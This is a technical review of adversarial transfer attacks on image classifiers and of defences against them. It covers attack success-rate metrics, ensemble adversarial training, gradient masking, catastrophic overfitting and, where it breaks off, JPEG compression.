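# Testing adversarial attacks on defended image classifiers: ensemble adversarial training, JPEG compression and random padding

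## How a transfer attack is made and scored

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. For example, a person still sees a washing machine in the altered image, but the network returns another label. Researchers design attacks, which produce such images, and defences, which change how a classifier is trained or add processing steps around it so that these images no longer cause errors.

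Since 2017, researchers have usually tested attacks against defenses by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and then trying them on a fixed group of defended networks. Some of the defended networks were trained on adversarial examples. Others compress each image as a JPEG before classifying it, or randomly resize and pad it. The test yields a percentage, and the conclusions people draw from it depend heavily on how they compute it and what they think it measures.

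### The limit on the change

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most that any pixel value may change. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most of these tests set ε to 16. A value of 120 may then change to anything from 104 to 136, while a value of 250 can rise only to 255. Papers that rescale pixel values to the range 0 to 1 write the same limit as 16/255.

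Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, changed each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, because viewers see a change of that size as faint noise, if they notice it at all, and attacks within that limit can still cause many errors. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that at 16/255 an attack that only needs to cause some wrong answer may succeed by damaging the picture in general, even if the networks share no weakness, and their main test uses 4/255.

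*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple argument for why such small changes matter. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n even though the limit on each pixel stays the same, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less because its contributions tend to cancel.

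### What the attacker has to work with

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target model's parameters and gradients. In a query-based attack, the attacker lacks this access but can send images to the target and adjust them based on its outputs. Some query-based attacks need the target's confidence scores, while others need only the label it returns. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the adversarial example on a surrogate model, a separate network they have full access to, and then tries it on the target. They don't use the target's parameters, gradients or outputs to make the example.

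In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) survey 164 attacks on image classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see. They consider the setting where the attacker cannot query the target the hardest, because the attacker never learns from a failure. For example, a malware author may be unable to test files against the victim's filter. They also describe hybrid attacks, which start from a surrogate model and are refined with queries to the target.

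Transfer works because networks share many of their errors. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) found that a relatively large fraction of adversarial examples also fool networks with different layers or starting weights, and even networks trained on a separate set of images. Most tests are easier for the attacker than that last case. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) notes that nearly all recent transfer attacks assume access to the target's training data, or to a surrogate trained on the same data. "No access to the target" therefore means no access to its parameters, gradients or outputs, but usually doesn't rule out access to its training data.

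### Three update rules

The basic attacks all use the surrogate's loss J(x, y), which grows as the surrogate gives less probability to the true label y of image x. The gradient of J with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper, takes one full-length step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

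Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. The iterated form, I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method", takes T smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh each time:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and inside the 0 to 255 scale. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the common settings as ε = 16/255 with 10 steps of 1.6/255, so a pixel pushed in the same direction at every step reaches the limit on the last one.

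Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running memory of past gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, is

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

with g starting at zero. The division puts gradients from different steps on one scale, and μ sets how quickly old ones fade. At the usual μ = 1 nothing fades and g is the plain sum of all gradients so far, so one contrary gradient does not turn a pixel around unless it outweighs the rest. At μ = 0 the rule is I-FGSM again.

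### The usual test, and what iteration does in it

A typical results table has a block of rows for each surrogate, a row for each attack and a column for each target. Dong and colleagues set the pattern with seven networks. Four had ordinary training: Inception v3 and v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet. The other three (Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens) came from ensemble adversarial training, in which part of the training material consists of adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks. These are the success rates, in per cent, for images made on Inception v3 with ε = 16, turned here so that each target has a row:

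| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3 (the surrogate, white-box) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inc-v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| IncRes-v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| Res-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inc-v3ens3 (defended) | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| Inc-v3ens4 (defended) | 10.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| IncRes-v2ens (defended) | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

I-FGSM is much more successful than FGSM on the surrogate itself. FGSM assumes the loss rises linearly over the whole distance, which is often false at ε = 16, whereas I-FGSM recomputes the gradient after every short step. But I-FGSM does worse than FGSM on every other network in the table.

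The usual explanation for why iterated attacks transfer less well is overfitting: the repeated steps reach a peak in the surrogate's loss that other networks don't share. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had already reported the weaker transfer and suggested overfitting as a possible reason, but did not study it. Dong and colleagues supplied some evidence. As they raised the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM's success on the other networks gradually fell while MI-FGSM's stayed high, and successive MI-FGSM steps pointed in more similar directions than I-FGSM's. These results fit the overfitting explanation but don't prove it. Dong and colleagues note that steadier steps also make the perturbation larger overall, even with every pixel inside the limit, and that this may also help transfer.

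Most later attacks extend MI-FGSM, for example with random resizing (input diversity) or image shifts (translation-invariant attacks). Many papers test them on a fixed set of 1,000 images from a 2017 competition, similar in style to those in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

### What the success rate counts

Write f for the target, and let $x_i^{adv}$ be the adversarial version of image $x_i$, whose true label is $y_i$. The simplest attack success rate is the share of all N adversarial examples that the target gets wrong:

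$$\mathrm{ASR}_{all} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i]$$

where the symbol 𝟙 counts 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The 2026 benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues uses this formula. It charges the attack with every error, including those the target makes on the untouched images. The alternative is to count only images that the target first gets right:

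$$\mathrm{ASR}_{correct} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]}$$

Suppose a target misclassifies 230 of 1,000 images when they are clean and 430 under attack, including the same 230. The error rate under attack is 43.0% over all images, but 26.0% (200/770) over the 770 images that the target first classified correctly. An attack that changed nothing would score 23.0% on the first measure and zero on the second.

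A third base is the set of images that both the surrogate and the target classify correctly. If, in the same hypothetical case, the surrogate gets 700 of those 770 images right and 170 of the 200 new errors are among the 700, the rate is 170/700, or 24.3%.

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, warn that results on the three bases differ by whole percentage points, and they label each table with the base used. They think attack performance should be measured on all images and that the narrower bases suit questions about gradients. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses the second base for attack success, because it separates the errors an attack causes from existing errors and so makes targets of different clean accuracy easier to compare. The second base seems the better choice for tables of defended classifiers, since a defence can itself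 change the clean error rate. The choice matters less when comparing two attacks against one target, because much the same clean errors affect both figures.

Choosing only images that every network classifies correctly avoids the problem. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 images that all seven networks classified correctly, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, used 5,000 chosen the same way, so the three bases are the same in both papers. A target added later may misclassify some of the images, so the bases may differ for that target. Li and colleagues also chose 5,000 images that all their targets classified correctly, but they report the targets' accuracy instead of a success rate, partly so that others can add targets without choosing the images again.

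Published attack scores may include clean errors. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM score 54.6%, 36.5% and 57.9% on VGG-16, an undefended network. On one adversarially trained target they score 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6%. Attacks of such different strength would be unlikely to score so similarly if they caused most of the errors. It is more likely that the defended network misclassifies a large share of these images even without an attack, but we would need its clean error rate to know how large.

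*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" over only those examples that already fooled the surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues scored one experiment both this way and over all the images, using two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights. For an iterated attack aimed at the least likely label, 13% of the examples that fooled the first copy also fooled the second, while the second copy's error over all the images was 32%. Mistakes on clean images roughly account for the gap, because a network of this kind gets about 22% of them wrong, and 13% of the remaining 78% adds another 10 points.

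Counting only examples that fooled the surrogate can also change how attacks compare, because each attack is then scored on a different set of images. Between the same two networks, FGSM has a transfer rate of 56% against 46% for the basic iterative method when scored this way, but 52% against 51% over all images. For this pair at least, much of the transfer advantage found for single-step attacks therefore came from the scoring method.

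Even with the base fixed, figures from different papers are rarely comparable. Jiang and Chen ran nominally the same MI-FGSM attack, from one surrogate to one target, in two software libraries and got 68.6% and 42.2%. The libraries have different defaults for the number of steps, step size and image preprocessing.

### One rate, two readings

MI-FGSM fooled Inc-v3ens3 on 15.1% of images, which is a success for the attack because it is twice the 7.5% of I-FGSM. The result also looks good for the defence, since the network still classified 84.9% of the images correctly. Researchers used both readings from the start. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) presented resistance to examples transferred from other networks as evidence for its defence. Dong and colleagues presented success against those defended networks as evidence for their attack, and also offered the attack as a benchmark for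 defences.

Judging an attack by its transfer rate requires comparing it with at least one strong alternative, using the same targets, images, perturbation budget and number of steps for every attack. The rate may also need to be adjusted for the target, since a low rate can come from a network that also resists direct attack. Wang and colleagues, in their work on shared vulnerabilities, therefore divide the transfer rate by the white-box rate on the same target.

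Treating the success rate as a measure of the defence requires much more evidence, because a low rate has several possible causes. The network may be robust, the attack may be weak, or the surrogate may be unlike the target. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a defended model can have plenty of adversarial examples and still appear robust if its weaknesses differ enough from the surrogate's. Dong and colleagues, for example, raised success on Inc-v3ens3 from 15.1% to 37.6%, without changing the defended network, by making the images on the six other networks together and doubling the steps to 20. For claims about a defence, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works, and recommends adaptive attacks, designed against that particular defence, alongside any transfer test.

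## Ensemble adversarial training and the three Inception targets

The three defended Inception networks in the usual test came from an attempt to fix an earlier defence. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network partly on adversarial examples made from its own gradients, and it learned to resist the kind of attack used in training. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues showed that much of this resistance was only apparent. Training had made the network's gradients less useful to an attacker, but adversarial images made on other networks still fooled it. They therefore took some of the adversarial examples for training from other, fixed networks.

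### The objective and its cheap approximation

Adversarial training puts adversarial examples into the training data with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

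Here θ is the network's weights and δ is the perturbation. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If the resulting loss is close to zero, almost no image has a harmful perturbation within the budget. But this holds only for the true maximum, which nobody can usually compute for a large network, so training relies on the perturbations an attack finds.

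FGSM, the attack that needs the least computation, approximates the loss as linear around the image. If g is the gradient at x, the approximate loss at x + δ is J(x) plus the sum of δᵢgᵢ over all pixel values. Each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which is the FGSM step. FGSM is therefore guaranteed to solve the inner problem only if the loss is linear over the whole budget.

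Kurakin and colleagues used a variant, the single-step least-likely class method (Step-LL):

$$x^{adv} = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{LL}))$$

where y_LL is the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. The minus sign moves the image towards that class. They chose Step-LL because, of the single-step methods they compared, it and a version with a random target class gave the best accuracy and also helped the network resist other single-step attacks. They advised against measuring robustness with FGSM because of an effect they called label leaking: networks trained on FGSM images classified such images more accurately than clean ones. They believed that FGSM, which computes its step from the true label, leaves a recognisable trace of that label in the image. Step-LL doesn't use the true label.

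Adversarial training replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with Step-LL versions. It drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for each image, because a network trained at one fixed ε resisted only attacks at that ε. Accuracy on Step-LL images at ε = 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 points. Against the iterated form of the same attack, the network classified only 1.5% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary Inception v3. Training on iterated examples took a lot of computation and brought no benefit in these experiments.

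This weakness looked tolerable because iterated attacks transferred poorly. An attacker without access to the network would have to rely on single-step attacks, which the network seemed to withstand.

### How training can weaken the attack instead of the error

Single-step training replaces the inner maximum with the output of the attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[J(\theta;\, x^{adv}(\theta),\, y)\big]$$

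The adversarial image now depends on θ, because the attack computes it from the gradients of the network in training. Changing the weights can therefore lower this loss in two ways. The network may become robust, so that no allowed perturbation raises the loss much. Or its loss surface may bend so sharply near each image that the gradient there points nowhere useful. In that case

$$J(\theta;\, x^{adv}(\theta),\, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

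and harmful perturbations still exist, but the single step misses them. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. The training loss can be equally low in both cases, so nothing in the objective favours the robust network. It is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

They tested for it on the Inception v3 network of Kurakin and colleagues (here Inc-v3adv) and on an Inception-ResNet v2 they trained the same way (IncRes-v2adv). The table gives error rates in per cent over 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16. These rates include the networks' errors on clean images, which are 22.0% for Inc-v3adv. The transfer column gives the highest error rate among images made on the other networks in the experiment.

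| Target | Step-LL, white-box | Step-LL, worst transfer | R+Step-LL, white-box | Two-step Iter-LL, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3 | 69.6 | 43.8 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inc-v3adv | 26.6 | 36.3 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| IncRes-v2 | 50.7 | 38.0 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| IncRes-v2adv | 21.4 | 31.0 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

A white-box attack, which has full access to the target network, should cause more error than an attack transferred from another network. It does on the ordinary networks, but on the adversarially trained networks it causes less. Step-LL causes 26.6% error on Inc-v3adv when computed on that network itself, but about 36% when computed on any of four other networks. An attacker with full access could also have used the transferred images, so the white-box attack missed adversarial examples that exist.

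R+Step-LL is a test that Tramèr and colleagues devised to get past the bent region. It takes a random step before computing the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x^{adv} = x' - (\epsilon-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'}J(x', y_{LL}))$$

The random step moves every pixel value up or down by α, here half of ε, and the gradient step uses the rest of ε. The attack still needs only one gradient. It raised the error on Inc-v3adv from 26.6% to 64.8%, or about 38 points. The error on the ordinary Inception v3 also rose, by about 10 points, so part of the increase is unrelated to adversarial training.

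The last column allows a comparison between two-step Iter-LL, which computes a gradient for each step, and R+Step-LL, which makes its first move at random. On Inc-v3adv the random move worked better, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. The conclusion doesn't extend to IncRes-v2adv, where the two-step attack was stronger.

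Step-LL images made on Inc-v3adv caused 31.1% error on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for those made on the ordinary Inception v3, so the images themselves had become weaker. This ruled out the simpler explanation that the network had merely memorised what Step-LL images look like. If it had, images made on Inc-v3adv should have fooled other networks as well as before.

Step-LL was also weaker against Inc-v3adv when measured by loss. On 1,000 images, it reached about 19% of the loss that an iterated attack could reach on the ordinary Inception v3, and about 7% on Inc-v3adv. The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on Inc-v3adv. The average gradient of Inc-v3adv was larger than that of the ordinary network, so flat gradients can't explain why Step-LL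 was weaker against it.

The fault also appeared on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. One adversarially trained MNIST network had 3.7% error under white-box FGSM and 29.3% on FGSM images transferred from a different architecture. The problem was mostly absent in an architecture that randomly drops some input pixels during training, presumably because the dropped pixels made the training attacks more varied. Tramèr and colleagues didn't drop input pixels on ImageNet, where earlier work had found that doing so lowers accuracy considerably.

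### The remedy and the networks behind it

If the trouble is that the trained weights control the strength of the attack, other weights can supply the attack. Ensemble adversarial training does this as follows:

1. Take several networks that have already had ordinary training, and keep their weights fixed.
2. For each batch, choose a source at random: either the network in training or one of the fixed networks.
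3. Compute Step-LL perturbations on the source for half the images in the batch, and put the perturbed images in place of the clean ones.
4. Update the network in training on the mixed batch, using the correct labels, and move on to the next batch.

When a fixed source network generates the adversarial images, the network in training cannot weaken them by distorting its own loss surface. It can lower its loss on them only by classifying them better. Whether the images come close to the true inner maximum depends on transfer, and an image that fools the source has a fair chance of also fooling the network in training.

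The fixed networks can also reduce the computation needed for training, because their gradients never change and need computing only once for the whole training set. Tramèr and colleagues didn't precompute them, and instead used batches of 16 on each of 50 machines. Both Inception v3 models needed 280 passes through the data, compared with the 187 reported for Inc-v3adv. Tramèr and colleagues attributed the difference to the harder examples and the smaller batches.

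They trained three models in this way and tested all three with images from the same held-out networks:

| Trained model | Fixed networks used in training | Networks held out for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | Inception v3; ResNet v2 (50 layers) | Inception v4; ResNet v1 (50); ResNet v2 (101) |
| Inc-v3ens4 | Inception v3; ResNet v2 (50); Inception-ResNet v2 | The same three |
| IncRes-v2ens | Inception v3; Inception-ResNet v2 | The same three |

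The number in each model's name is one higher than the number of fixed networks used in its training, because it also counts the network being trained. *Adversarially trained ImageNet models*, Kurakin's notes accompanying the released files, lists ensembles of three, four and three networks for the models. The network being trained supplied a third of the adversarial examples for Inc-v3ens3 and a quarter for Inc-v3ens4.

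The middle column matters for later attack papers because all three models trained on images made with an ordinary Inception v3. That network is also the surrogate behind the results table in the previous section, and it has been one of the most common surrogates since. The three models have therefore trained against attacks from this kind of network, though only single-step ones. They haven't trained against attacks from Inception v4 or a 152-layer ResNet. This difference can partly explain why two surrogates give different success rates on the same target.

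### What the 2017 tests found

For each model, Tramèr and colleagues ran five attacks (Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, I-FGSM and a multi-step attack called PGD) on each of the three held-out networks and on the three together. They reported the worst of the 20 error rates. The figures below are percentages at ε = 16, and the last column is the worst transferred error minus the clean error.

| Model | Clean error | Step-LL, white-box | Worst transferred attack | Increase over clean |
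|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3 | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| Inc-v3adv | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 | 18.8 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 | 10.4 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 | 9.2 |
| IncRes-v2 | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 | 24.8 |
| IncRes-v2adv | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 | 14.7 |
| IncRes-v2ens | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 6.8 |

The increases are approximate, because the clean errors come from the full test set and the attack errors from 10,000 images. For IncRes-v2ens, the paper gives a loss of 7.4 points instead of 6.8. Even so, transferred attacks raised error only about half as much with the new method as they did with the single-step models, while clean error was up to about two points higher.

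Adding a third fixed network made little difference (33.4% for Inc-v3ens4 and 34.0% for Inc-v3ens3). Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mainly from separating the attack from the trained weights, and only slightly from the variety of sources.

The same change raised the white-box Step-LL error from 30.0% to 43.3%, which the paper attributes to the smaller share of the model's own examples in its training. The increase isn't necessarily bad, because some of it may mean that the gradients had become informative again. Inc-v3adv's error was low, at 26.6%, because the attack was failing. Inc-v3ens4 is the only one of the five defended models in the table whose white-box Step-LL error exceeds its worst transferred error.

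Other measurements suggest that gradient masking had decreased but not disappeared. Step-LL reached about 13% of the loss produced by an iterated attack on Inc-v3ens3 and 18% on Inc-v3ens4, compared with 7% on Inc-v3adv and 19% on the ordinary network. On IncRes-v2ens it reached 14%, up from 8% with single-step training. The two-step attack was again stronger than R+Step-LL, so an extra gradient step was more effective than a random step.

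They also searched around 500 images for mutually perpendicular perturbations that each fooled the network, looking for at most 100 per image. For the ordinary Inception v3, 30% of the images had more than 50. For Inc-v3adv, at ε of 10 or more, roughly 80% of the images had none and most of the others had at least 90. For Inc-v3ens3, only a small fraction of images had many. However, the search follows the network's gradient, so finding no perturbations can mean either that the image is safe or that the gradient is masked. The search results therefore support the case for Inc-v3ens3 only together with the measurements of the loss.

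The results on MNIST were less consistent, varying with both the architecture and the fixed networks used in training. For the architecture whose worst error on transferred attacks was 29.3% after ordinary adversarial training, using one fixed network reduced the error to 17.2% and using three reduced it to 14.5%. For a fully connected architecture, one fixed network raised the error from 32.5% to 38.6%, and three lowered it only to 29.8%.

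### The theorem and its condition

Tramèr and colleagues also give a theorem for the method, taken from the theory of learning from several sources of data. Informally, a model that resists the fixed attacks used in training has bounded error on a future attack, provided that attack is not "much stronger", on average, than the fixed ones.

The formal version in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* makes the condition precise. Let A₁ to A_k be the training attacks, each understood as a source of perturbed images with correct labels, and A* the future attack. For N training examples, with probability at least 1 − p, every network h in the class H under consideration satisfies

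$$\big|\hat{R}(h, A_{train}) - R(h, A^*)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{disc}_H(A_{train}, A^*) + 2R_N(H) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

The left side is the gap between the average loss on the training attacks and the expected loss on the future one. On the right, R_N(H) measures how flexible the class of networks is, and it shrinks as N grows, as does the last term. The discrepancy is the part specific to attacks:

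$$\mathrm{disc}_H(A_{train}, A^*) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\,\sup_{h_1,h_2\in H}\Big|\Pr_{A_i}[h_1 = h_2] - \Pr_{A^*}[h_1 = h_2]\Big|$$

The discrepancy measures how differently two networks from the class can agree on images from training attack i and on images from the future attack. It is the largest difference (the supremum) between those two agreement rates over all pairs of networks in the class. Suppose two networks agree on 90% of the images from every training attack but on only 40% of those from a new one. The discrepancy is then at least 0.5. If the loss runs from 0 to 1, the bound allows the loss on the new attack to be 0.5 higher than in training, which is a very weak guarantee.

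The theorem thus states a condition under which the defense would work against future attackers, but it gives no reason to expect the condition to hold. Nobody can compute the discrepancy for an attack that doesn't exist yet. Even for a known attack, computing it would require taking a supremum over every pair of networks in the class. The proof also leaves out the clean images and the examples that the model makes on itself, although the paper describes the extension to them as easy. Tramèr and colleagues thought stronger formal guarantees were out of reach for ImageNet, and relied on their experiments rather than the bound.

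The 34.0% error rate in the table means that the strongest of the 20 attacks caused new errors on about 14% of the images that Inc-v3ens3 classified correctly when clean, assuming that the images it already misclassified stayed misclassified under attack. Later in 2017, Dong and colleagues reached 37.6% on the same network, which is far higher than 14%, but they used different images and surrogates, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note on later work, reporting that the best transfer attack they knew of left IncRes-v2ens with 22% accuracy.

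### What the models never resisted

The original paper states that ensemble adversarial training does not protect against white-box Iter-LL or R+Step-LL. It omits the figures but describes them as similar to those for Inc-v3adv. R+Step-LL caused 64.8% error on Inc-v3adv, and the iterated attack of Kurakin and colleagues left such a network with 1.5% accuracy. Nearly every image therefore has a harmful perturbation within ε = 16.

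Tramèr and colleagues considered this acceptable because they assumed an attacker with no access to the target. Strong white-box attacks help such an attacker only if the images they produce transfer to the target, and in 2017 they transferred poorly. For instance, R+Step-LL images made on Inception v4 caused 31.4% error on Inc-v3adv, while plain Step-LL images caused 36.3%. The strongest transferred attacks in their main test were also single-step, FGSM in particular.

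The defence therefore relied on the observation that attacks strong enough to find the remaining adversarial examples would overfit to the surrogate. Momentum and later methods were designed to prevent this overfitting. The three models are a sensible test for such attacks because they resist older single-step transfer attacks but still have many adversarial examples. A high success rate against them shows that an attacker can find these examples, whose existence was already clear from the 2017 paper, without access to the models' internals.

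The models became standard targets partly because their creators released the weights and partly because of a competition at that year's NIPS conference, where IncRes-v2ens came first in an early round.

### Multi-step training and the return of the old fault

A more direct remedy for a weak inner attack is to train against a stronger one. Mądry and colleagues trained on examples from projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially I-FGSM started from a random point within the budget. To check whether PGD comes close to the true maximum loss, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations but with very similar losses. They acknowledge that a rare, much worse perturbation could still exist, but the result suggests that gradient-based methods would have trouble finding it.

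Their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks they tried and more than 64% against transferred ones. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* that training with k attack steps takes about k times as long as ordinary training, which for a while made the method impractical for large collections such as ImageNet.

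By 2019 other researchers had applied multi-step adversarial training to ImageNet. In their 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the resulting models had plausible white-box robustness and superseded their own. They described the method as the state of the art against a fixed type of perturbation, whether or not the attacker has access to the model. The 2017 error rates therefore show how one defence fared against the attacks of its time, and attack papers that still use the three models are testing a defence its creators regard as outdated.

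Single-step adversarial training is still used because it takes little compute. Tramèr and colleagues had tried it on MNIST with a random step before the gradient step. Their network correctly classified more than 90% of images made this way, but only 18.0% of images from a 20-step PGD attack. In 2020 Wong and colleagues made nearly the same method work by tuning the step sizes and stopping training early. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) instead adds penalty terms to the loss that counteract gradient masking.

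Early stopping matters because of what researchers now call catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes it as robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly falling to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while robustness to FGSM rises quickly. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes it from robust overfitting, in which robustness declines gradually.

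In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM training at ε = 8 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Over a single epoch, accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5%. During the 100 batches when most of this drop occurred, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, the same symptom that Tramèr and colleagues had measured on Inc-v3adv. Accuracy against a weak three-step attack rose to 86%, so testing with that attack alone would not have revealed the failure.

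Pan's explanation also fits the degenerate minimum of 2017. Moving in a straight line from a still-robust running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed about 70% or more of the robustness. Because the loss is so similar at both points, training does little to push the weights back. Pan's fix resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on a validation set drops by more than 8 percentage points. This works only for methods whose running average stays robust, which excludes plain FGSM training.

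Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast methods with the same networks, data and training schedule. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3 | 1,996 |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1 | 1,902 |
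| LIET, a recent single-step method | 50.0 | 2,605 |
| PGD | 44.3 | 6,954 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 | 7,027 |

The FGSM figure is far above zero because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best on a validation set, which may date from before a collapse. A random start helps on average but unreliably, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. On CIFAR-10, LIET beats plain PGD training by a wide margin but falls slightly short of PGD training with averaged weights. Pan's later method reaches 50.45% on CIFAR-10, level with PGD training with averaged weights. None of its four runs collapsed, though Pan notes that so few runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

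## JPEG compression as a defence

The JPEG defence compresses and decompresses each incoming image before it is classified. Unlike ensemble adversarial training, this preprocessing step leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. JPEG was an obvious candidate because it is fast, widely available and designed to discard detail that people barely notice, which is also where adversarial perturbations tend to occur.

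### How JPEG changes an image

Encoding takes five steps:

1. Convert red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. Halve the resolution of the colour channels in each direction.
3. Cut every channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
4. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from completely flat to very fine. Each pattern gets a coefficient that gives its strength.
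5. Divide each coefficient by a number called the quantisation step, and round to the nearest whole number.

The encoder then packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss. To decode, software multiplies each number by its step and reverses the other operations. A coefficient C with step Q therefore comes back as

$$\hat{C} = Q \cdot \mathrm{round}(C/Q)$$

Almost all the loss happens in steps 2 and 5. *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (Shin and Song, 2017) gives the standard tables of quantisation step sizes, which are generally much larger for fine patterns than for coarse ones. At quality 50, the step sizes for brightness range from 10 to 121. They are half as large at quality 75 and twice as large at quality 25, so lower quality settings round more coarsely.

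### What rounding does to a perturbation

If a coefficient is 23 and the quantisation step is 10, JPEG divides to get 2.3, rounds to 2, and decodes the coefficient as 20. If an attacker adds 1.5, the coefficient becomes 24.5, which also decodes to 20, so JPEG removes the perturbation. If the attacker instead adds 3, the coefficient becomes 26, which decodes to 30, so JPEG enlarges the change from 3 to 10.

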